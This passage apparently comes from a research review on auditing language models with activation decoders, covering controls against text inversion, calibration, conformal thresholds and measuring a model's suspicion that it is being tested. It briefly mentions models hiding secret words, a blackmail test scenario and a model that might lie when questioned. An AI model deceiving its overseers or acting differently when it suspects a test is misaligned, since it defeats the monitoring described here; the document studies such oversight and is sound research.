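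Jakkli and colleagues also took 15 cases where the oracle had been right and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason. They kept the tokens at the chosen positions the same.

| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave the new reason, using a keyword from just before the chosen tokens | 8 |
| Did not change | 5 |
| Changed to a wrong reason | 2 |

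In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. It originally used an algebraic identity, and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. After the edit, the model checked only the last digit, and the oracle reported uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit". The oracle read the same tokens both times (". Wait,"), so its answer must have depended on the activations. But the words "units digit" came just before those tokens, so text inversion could explain the new answer.

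This test doesn't prove text inversion either, because citing a nearby keyword is often the easiest way to correctly explain why a model backtracked. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hadn't filtered out edited transcripts that already contained the answer.

### Where the oracle did read something

The clearest positive result came from steering. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept of a pirate to the target model's activations at different strengths. At strength 0.15, the model's reply was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read it detected no change, but the oracle described the target model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". A user running a text-only control hopes for this pattern, in which the oracle finds a concept that the text gives no clue to. At strength 1.0, the target model wrote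 only a string of fours and the oracle returned nothing.

They suggest that this could explain why the oracles succeed on fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning on a narrow subject may work much like adding a large constant vector. The secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues fits this idea. Text inversion can't explain its result, because the NLAs named each fine-tuned model's own word far more often than the other words, even when the text was identical.

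The oracle also did better on tasks close to its training data. It chose the right reason for backtracking from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same tokens, a difference of three questions out of 15. When predicting tokens in the model's reasoning, it had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and completeness) of 0.38 for the next tokens and 0.45 for the previous ones, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for a language model given the text.

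Jakkli and colleagues say their results made them meaningfully more pessimistic about current oracles, but that they may have evaluated the oracles badly or used them for the wrong tasks. They expect better training to help, particularly on reasoning transcripts and on admitting uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues have since trained oracles on text written by the target model and made other changes. They report marginal gains in capability and substantial gains in ease of use.

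### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

The no-activation control mattered most in Jakkli and colleagues' tests on censored topics. They asked three questions on each of three topics and counted how often the answer revealed that the target model was censoring something.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
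| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

On every topic, the oracle did at least as well without the activations. Its training seems to have weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen, so it could give the censored facts from memory. These answers were often true, but they don't show what the target model was representing, and a user couldn't discover this by checking them only against the historical record.

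Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied the same problem with two earlier kinds of decoder: LIT, the training method behind LatentQA, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without any special training. They tested both on tasks from previous papers, such as naming a country's currency from activations on a text about the country. On Llama-3.1-8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, while the same model reading the text instead of the activations also got 64%. On Ministral-8B, the model got 68% by reading the text, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

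Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstruction and the question. The ordinary Llama again averaged about 64%, the same as LIT. So these tasks can't distinguish a decoder that reads the target's knowledge from one that recovers the text and answers the question itself. LIT could work by recovering the text, but this result doesn't prove that it does.

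To separate the two, they fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, like those in the oracle test described earlier. One version of the data kept the usual associations between names and attributes, another shuffled the attributes, and a third used invented attributes. The decoders had not seen any of the biographies. The table gives accuracy averaged over six attributes.

| Biographies | LIT | Patchscopes | Llama without activations |
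|---|---|---|---|
| Usual associations | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| Invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when a name gave a clue to the answer. Patchscopes' 12% is probably inflated, because the method produces one answer per layer and is scored as correct if any of them is right. When the target model had learned the shuffled attributes, the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. The decoders apparently inferred a likely country or food from the name, rather than using what the target had learned.

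In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained a decoder on facts about the invented people and gave it activations from a target model that had not been trained on those facts. A decoder that reported only what the target had learned would score 0%. LIT scored 12% to 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored 24% to 50%. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, because the decoder's training included roughly ten or fewer possible values for each attribute. A lucky guess would still be a confabulation, because the target had not learned the answer.

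The study used only models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks. Its decoders also had less varied training than current oracles. The narrower training may matter, because Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved their oracles' results. Those oracles could also recover biographical facts that a target model had learned in fine-tuning.

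### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Comparing a decoder with the text is harder when the question is why a model behaved as it did, because nobody has a list of correct answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a description helps predict the result of an experiment.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. So a good explanation of the error should help someone predict that renaming the parameters will almost eliminate it.

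They collected thousands of such cases by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behavior in real conversations and test possible causes. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept true claims where the measured change was at least 50 points and false claims where it was at most 15. An AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small set of features with short labels.

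The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool uses and token positions.

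A judge found that the descriptions explicitly stated the cause of the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the NLA mostly repeated patterns the agent could already see in the transcript.

The agents did use the descriptions, and this sometimes helped. Gemma explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, but the code was left over from a decompiler. At every token of the explanation, the NLA's description mentioned preventing optimization and never decompilers. One agent correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association between the code and preventing optimization, and would repeat it without the surrounding decompiler output.

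In another case, a user asked about the goals that Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default value of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions at that token mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. These descriptions may well have depended on the activation and were at least roughly on topic, but they misled the agent about the cause.

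Over all the claims, the NLA's descriptions tended to make Opus think that an edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit did matter, and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. When the descriptions don't mention a cause, an agent seems to treat that as evidence against the cause, which is a mistake if the descriptions almost never mention causes.

The experiment measures whether descriptions add anything useful to a transcript, so a true description that repeats the transcript gets no credit. It also covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors with narrowly fine-tuned models, where the descriptions often mention the hidden subject even though it never appears in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt, so an unexpected word in the description is less likely to reveal the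 cause. Karvonen and colleagues do not settle whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that activations can still add information to a model's written reasoning if researchers trace how a change to the prompt affects those activations. It found that much of the effect passed through tokens in the question and filler tokens rather than through the meaningful words of the response. But this method intervenes on the model. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out such interventions because they come close to running the experiment that the agent has to predict.

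### Corroborating a finding

When a description makes an important claim, a user can check it with a method that doesn't generate text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the rigged calculator, which returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had later looked back at its own result.

They tested this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem. When the model wrote the final answer, it drew more strongly on this earlier result than on the tool's 492. This is good evidence for the NLA's account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the descriptions' references to deception.

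This explanation can be guessed without an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause, and both models gave this explanation as their first guess in all ten attempts. For each of the four NLA case studies the researchers checked, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A text-only control would therefore have flagged these explanations as guessable, although the researchers had independent evidence for them. A guessable explanation can still be correct, but the NLA's output adds less evidence for it than it seems to.

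Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found strong overall agreement between NLA descriptions and sparse-autoencoder features, but the descriptions were often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history can support the theme of a description but not its claim about which chronicle the text mentions. Both methods use the same activation, so their agreement also can't rule out text inversion.

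Probes have a similar limit, but they can show whether a decoder missed something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle built from the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles built from models hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those built from models hiding the same word only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so in this case the error was in the oracles' output. However, the probes trained on the target models' activations, which were almost perfect, may have learned to recognize each fine-tuned model rather than the word.

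Changing the input or the model's state provides more independent evidence. When Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, which supports the descriptions' early mention of Russian. When they made test scenarios more realistic, the descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test less often. Steering with an edited description can provide stronger evidence by showing that the description's content affects the model's behavior.

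### Which controls can run on every description

A user can run the no-activation and swapped-activation controls routinely. For an oracle, the no-activation answer depends only on the question, so one set of answers can be reused for every activation. An NLA has a fixed prompt, so a user can build a library of descriptions of unrelated activations once and search it for each new claim. A claim that appears in many of them, such as a stock phrase about fiction or web text, probably depends little on the activation being described. The released NLAs write about 130 tokens per description, so a library of 1,000 descriptions requires generating only about 130,000 tokens.

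The text-only control requires a call to a language model for each question or description, and often a judge to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. This still takes little enough compute that an auditor can run the control on every description they plan to rely on.

| Method | Every description? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No activation or swapped activation | yes | extra runs of the decoder |
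| Text only | yes | an ordinary language model |
| Sparse-autoencoder features or probes | yes, for concepts they cover | a trained tool for the same layer |
| Matched tokens | selected cases | a new context that changes the model's state |
| Steering or attribution graphs | selected cases | access to the model's internals and a specific claim to test |
| Invented biographies | no, validates the decoder | target models with known new facts |
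| Predicting prompt edits | no, validates the decoder | many experiments with measured results |

Matched-token tests are hard to automate. When Jakkli and colleagues edited earlier reasoning, the target model often stopped backtracking or backtracked for an unrelated reason, and the researchers had to discard those cases. The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a no-activation control and tasks that text inversion can't solve as standard checks for evaluating oracles.

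## Setting a threshold and judging what a warning is worth

Most of these controls and scores produce a number, and the user still has to choose a threshold $\tau$. If a higher score $s$ means a more trustworthy description, the user keeps the description when $s \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses this rule for scientific reasoning and points out that moving $\tau$ trades coverage against error without retraining.

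When the score is a well-calibrated probability, the threshold can be calculated from the benefit of following up a true description and the harm of following up a false one. Suppose that following up a true description saves an auditor twelve hours and following up a false one wastes three. Following up a description with probability $p$ of being right then saves $12p - 3(1-p)$ hours on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.2. So an auditor collecting leads can reasonably keep descriptions that are probably false, while one who plans to publish a finding needs a much higher threshold. If the score is miscalibrated, this calculation puts the threshold in the wrong place, as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp warn, and the user has to set it from labelled examples.

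### Coverage and error

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) treats a model's decision not to answer as selective prediction. This standard framework always pairs coverage with risk, the share of kept answers that are wrong (1 minus precision). Each threshold gives one pair of values, and moving the threshold traces a curve. The area under that curve summarizes a score's performance over all thresholds, and a smaller area is better.

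The paper explains that the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) isn't enough on its own, because withholding answers at random lowers it without making the remaining answers more accurate. If a decoder gets 466 of 1,000 answers right and the user hides a random half, the number of visible errors falls from 534 to about 267, but about 53.4% of the visible answers are still wrong.

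The usual cutoff for a distance score fixes only the coverage, which is the share of reference activations that pass. Suppose there are 1,000 reference activations with one description each, and the cutoff passes 950 of them. If 100 of the 1,000 descriptions are true, between 5.3% and 10.5% of the passed descriptions are true, depending on how many of the 50 flagged ones are true. If 900 are true, the range is 89.5% to 94.7%. The share of passed descriptions that are true therefore depends almost entirely on the decoder.

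### The agreement filter, per 1,000 answers

Bauer and colleagues' filter keeps an answer when at least eight of ten samples agree. They published enough figures to fill in the whole table, assuming that the unfiltered accuracy of 46.6%, the coverage of 19.4% and the precision of 94.3% all describe the same set of answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Flagged | 283 | 523 | 806 |
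| Total | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The filter catches 98% of the errors and discards 61% of the correct answers. About 65% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 53% of all answers, so a flag is only slight evidence that an answer is false and is much less informative than a pass.

Keeping 194 answers at random would have left about 104 wrong ones, so most of the drop from 534 visible errors to 11 comes from showing fewer answers. The remaining drop, from 104 to 11, comes from choosing them well.

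### The same filter on a less accurate decoder

The precision of 94.3% belongs to a decoder that is right almost half the time. In the table above, 39.3% of right answers pass the filter and 2.1% of wrong ones do. If $\pi$ is the decoder's accuracy before filtering, and $a$ and $b$ are these two pass rates,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

At 10% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 answers are right and 900 are wrong. The filter keeps about 39 of the right ones and 19 of the wrong ones, so precision falls to about 68%, even though the filter separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

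The next table adds two accuracies from Lek and colleagues, who found support for 23.7% of the claims made by the released NLA for Gemma-3-27B and 7.4% of those made by the one for Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody has run the filter on those claims, so these rows show only the effect of the starting accuracy.

| Accuracy before filtering | Precision of kept answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 46.6% | 94% | 19.4% |
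| 23.7% | 86% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 5.8% |
| 7.4% | 60% | 4.8% |

Assuming that pass rates stay constant is probably optimistic. A decoder with low accuracy may repeat the same errors, and repeated errors agree with each other, so more of them may pass. If 6% of wrong answers passed instead of 2.1%, precision at 10% accuracy would be only 42%. A user who applies a published threshold to a new task therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the decoder's accuracy on that task, and ideally both pass rates.

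### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It needs a calibration set of $n$ labelled examples and a loss for each one. For descriptions, a simple choice is a loss $L_i(\tau)$ of 1 if the threshold keeps description $i$ and the description is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The user picks a target $\alpha$ and takes the most lenient threshold that satisfies

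$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

*CARE* (2026) uses this formula to limit hallucinations in machine-written medical summaries. With 500 labelled descriptions and a target of 5%, the user can keep at most 24 wrong descriptions, because (24 + 1)/501 is just under 0.05. The next description then has at most a 5% chance of being both kept and wrong. The method is only slightly conservative. *ReCIRC* (2026) reports that, under mild conditions and with losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$, which is 4.6% here.

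Even with this guarantee, if the chosen threshold keeps 100 of the 500 descriptions, 24 of those 100 can be wrong. A threshold that keeps no descriptions always satisfies the formula.

We cannot fix this by using the error rate among kept descriptions as the loss, because the proof requires a loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states this condition explicitly. In the invented table of ten descriptions near the start, raising the confidence threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 increases the error rate from 17% (one error in six kept descriptions) to 33% (one in three). A threshold of 0.90 keeps two descriptions, neither of them wrong.

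The guarantee is also an average over both the random choice of calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies. A user with an unlucky calibration set can therefore have an error rate above the target, and the errors can be concentrated in one kind of text or claim.

### Fifty-nine accepted cases

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers, which is usually what an auditor cares about. The method uses the calibration set to compute an upper confidence bound on that rate for each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target. The error rate is then below the target with a stated confidence, such as 95%, over the choice of calibration set.

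The simplest case is a threshold with no observed errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing $n$ independent accepted answers without an error would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 accepted answers, all correct. Each observed error increases the number of answers needed.

| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed for a 10% bound | For a 5% bound | For a 1% bound |
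|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Only accepted answers count, so at the agreement filter's coverage of 19.4%, a user has to label about 304 answers to get 59 accepted ones. The published filter would also miss a 5% target, because 11 errors among 194 accepted answers give an upper bound of about 9% on its error rate.

These numbers apply to one threshold fixed in advance. Someone who tries 50 thresholds and reports the best one will sometimes get a clean run by luck. In fixed-sequence testing, the user guards against this by listing the thresholds in order before looking at the labels, testing them one by one and stopping at the first failure. *CARE* uses a procedure like this for a second controller, which limits omissions and has two settings to choose at once. Combining two warning scores raises the same problem, since each has its own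 threshold.

The cases also have to be independent, and in decoder evaluations they often aren't. In Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's experiment, all 300 samples for each secret word came from one fine-tuned model. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy varied so much between words that the 6,000 samples are about as informative about accuracy on new words as 110 independent samples would be. 59 correct answers about "moon" would show very little about any other word. The same problem arises when a user labels many claims from one description or many tokens from one transcript.

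### When new cases differ from the calibration set

These guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a new case with any calibration case would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. An auditor who calibrates on secret words and then asks about hidden motives violates this assumption.

Even a small change, such as testing on new words, can affect calibration. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp fitted a curve that converts the probability of the answer word into an estimated accuracy (Platt scaling). In one test, they split the samples at random, so both halves contained the same words. In another, they fitted the curve on ten words and tested it on the other ten. The table shows the calibration error before and after scaling.

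| Oracle | Same words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 → 0.018 | 0.172 → 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.138 → 0.030 | 0.142 → 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.046 → 0.026 | 0.072 → 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 → 0.021 | 0.184 → 0.040 |

The correction worked on every oracle when the hidden words were the same. On new words, it still worked well for the two larger models, but it helped only modestly on Qwen3-8B and made things worse on Gemma-2-9B. Only the hidden words changed, not the original model, the prompts or the question. The words were randomly split only once, so other splits might give somewhat different numbers.

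If the user knows how the mix of cases has changed, weighting can repair part of the problem. Each calibration case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{share of such cases in the new data}}{\text{share of such cases in the calibration set}}$$

Suppose 1,000 calibration descriptions pass the threshold. Of these, 900 come from web text, with 2% wrong, and 100 come from agent transcripts, with 20% wrong, so the overall error rate is 3.8%. In the new data, 70% of the descriptions that pass come from agent transcripts. Reweighting the calibration cases to match this mix gives each web case a weight of 1/3 and each transcript case a weight of 7, which raises the estimated error rate at the same threshold to 14.6%.

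Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now largely determine the result. The effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which drops from 1,000 to 200 in this example.

Weighting can't correct for kinds of cases missing from the calibration set, as when it contains the ten old words but none of the ten new ones. Weighting also assumes that the error rate within each kind of case stays the same. If fine-tuning changes a target model so that the decoder misreads its agent transcripts 40% of the time instead of 20%, the weighted estimate will still be 14.6%, although the true rate is now 28.6%. A distance score may detect some of these changes, but measuring the new error rate requires new labels.

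### Claims about what a model believes

A claim such as "the model suspects a test" has no labels to calibrate on, because nobody can observe what the model believes. None of the methods above can therefore bound the error rate for such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used an NLA to measure evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe each one. A grader model then decided whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. Such references were hard to separate from descriptions of a task's format or subject. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions was positive.

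They used this rule's flag rate on coding transcripts from deployment (2 of 50, or 4%) as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, a 95% confidence interval for the true floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% or 8% is not clearly above it.

The floor also depends on how many tokens the user samples. If each description of an ordinary transcript had an independent chance $f$ of a false positive, the share of transcripts flagged with 50 tokens would be $1 - (1-f)^{50}$. A share of 4% corresponds to an $f$ of 0.08%. With 500 tokens and the same $f$, 34% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. Real descriptions aren't independent, but sampling more tokens can only raise the share, so a user who changes the number of tokens has to measure the floor again. By the same formula, if the grader wrongly marked 3% of ordinary descriptions, 78% of ordinary transcripts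 would be flagged with 50 tokens, so its false positive rate on ordinary descriptions must be much lower than its overall 3% disagreement rate.

In place of labels, the researchers used three manipulations that should change the model's suspicion in a known direction.

| Manipulation | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with deployment | more awareness in evaluations | above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
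| Steering towards or away from the belief | more or less awareness | expected direction on all six evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | less awareness | equal or lower on all 11 evaluations |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For the realism edits, Claude rewrote only the user's prompts. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Several of the differences were within noise, partly because many evaluations started near zero and had little room to fall.

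Together, the three results are good evidence that the measure responds to suspicion, but they show only the direction of the response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is uncalibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean a 20% degree of belief. They call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

Nor does 20% give the share of transcripts in which the model was suspicious. If $\pi$ is that share, $d$ the chance of detecting suspicion when it exists, and $f_t$ the floor for whole transcripts, the measured rate is

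$$q = d\,\pi + f_t\,(1 - \pi)$$

With $q = 0.20$ and $f_t = 0.04$, the true share is 17% if the rule detects every case, 35% if it detects half and 76% if it detects a quarter. Nobody knows $d$, but it was probably well below 1 in the blackmail scenario, where the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it.

Comparisons are safest when $d$ is about the same on both sides. A sample of fifty random tokens is more likely to miss a brief suspicion in a response of several thousand tokens than in a short one, so comparing the original and rewritten versions of one evaluation is safer than comparing a long agent task with a multiple-choice test.

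Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation might also show whether it suspected one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the model might work out the answer from the full transcript only once it is asked, and a deceptive model could lie. They acknowledge that simpler tools such as linear probes might pass the same tests.

Without labels, a threshold can limit false alarms on cases where the belief is very unlikely, but it can't guarantee that a given share of the flagged cases are real. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp argue that a good ordering matters more than a calibrated probability to an auditor looking for an unknown objective, since the auditor will check answers by hand, starting with the most confident.

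### An order for combining the warnings

No published study has tested all of these warnings together on an activation decoder, so the following order is a proposal. The checks are ordered from least to most work.

| Step | Check | What the user does if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the settings with the validation record | treats the published accuracy as unknown for this case |
| 2 | Compute the activation's distance from the validation examples | does the same, even though the settings match |
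| 3 | For an NLA, compute the reconstruction error | looks for a bug or a mismatched transcript |
| 4 | Measure agreement between samples, or recurrence across tokens | sets the claim aside, without calling it false |
| 5 | Run the no-activation, swapped-activation and text-only controls | stops counting the claim as evidence from the activation |

The first two steps concern the oracle's range, so a failure there should lower the description's expected accuracy rather than rule it out. Suppose an oracle is right 46.6% of the time inside its range and the user's best guess for its accuracy outside is 10%. If the pass rates stay the same, an answer that passes the agreement filter is about 94% likely to be right inside the range and 68% outside it. In step 3, a very large error is a reason to investigate, but a small one is not a reason to trust the description more. A claim that passes all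 five steps still needs an independent test, such as steering, if it matters for a decision.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of five independent checks flags 5% of good descriptions, together they flag 23%. Li and colleagues have a method for keeping the total under control. It converts each of $K$ scores into the conformal p-value described earlier, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and flags the answer if, for any $j$, the $j$-th smallest is at most

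$$\frac{\alpha}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

With three scores and false alarms capped at 10%, the limits for the p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.055. P-values of 0.030, 0.034 and 0.40 lead to a flag because the second smallest, 0.034, is below 0.036. Neither 0.030 nor 0.034 would be enough alone, because both are above 0.018. The full version lowers these limits slightly to allow for a finite calibration set.

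They tested the method on ordinary question answering with four families of language models, where it was more consistent than any single score. Like their cutoff for a single score, it limits only how many correct answers get flagged. If 100 of 1,000 answers are right, a method that flags 10% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones keeps 90 right answers and 450 wrong ones, a precision of 17%.

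An extra check can lower precision. At 10% accuracy, the agreement filter keeps about 39 right and 19 wrong answers per 1,000. If a second check removes a fifth of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, precision rises from 68% to 77%. But if the wrong answers that passed the first check also pass the second, precision falls to 63%, because the second check removes only right answers.

Results from ordinary language models suggest that errors that pass a first check are hard to remove. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Discarding the least confident fifth of these raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for a Mistral model and from 73.8% to 79.3% for a Qwen model. For Mistral, this removed about 76 wrong answers and 124 right ones of every 1,000 answers.

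To test whether the combination works, a user should therefore set every threshold on one labelled set, then count the errors among the descriptions that pass all the steps in a second labelled set, taken from different transcripts and target models. This takes a lot of labelling where accuracy is low. At the 5.8% coverage calculated above, getting 59 answers that pass would require labelling about 1,000.
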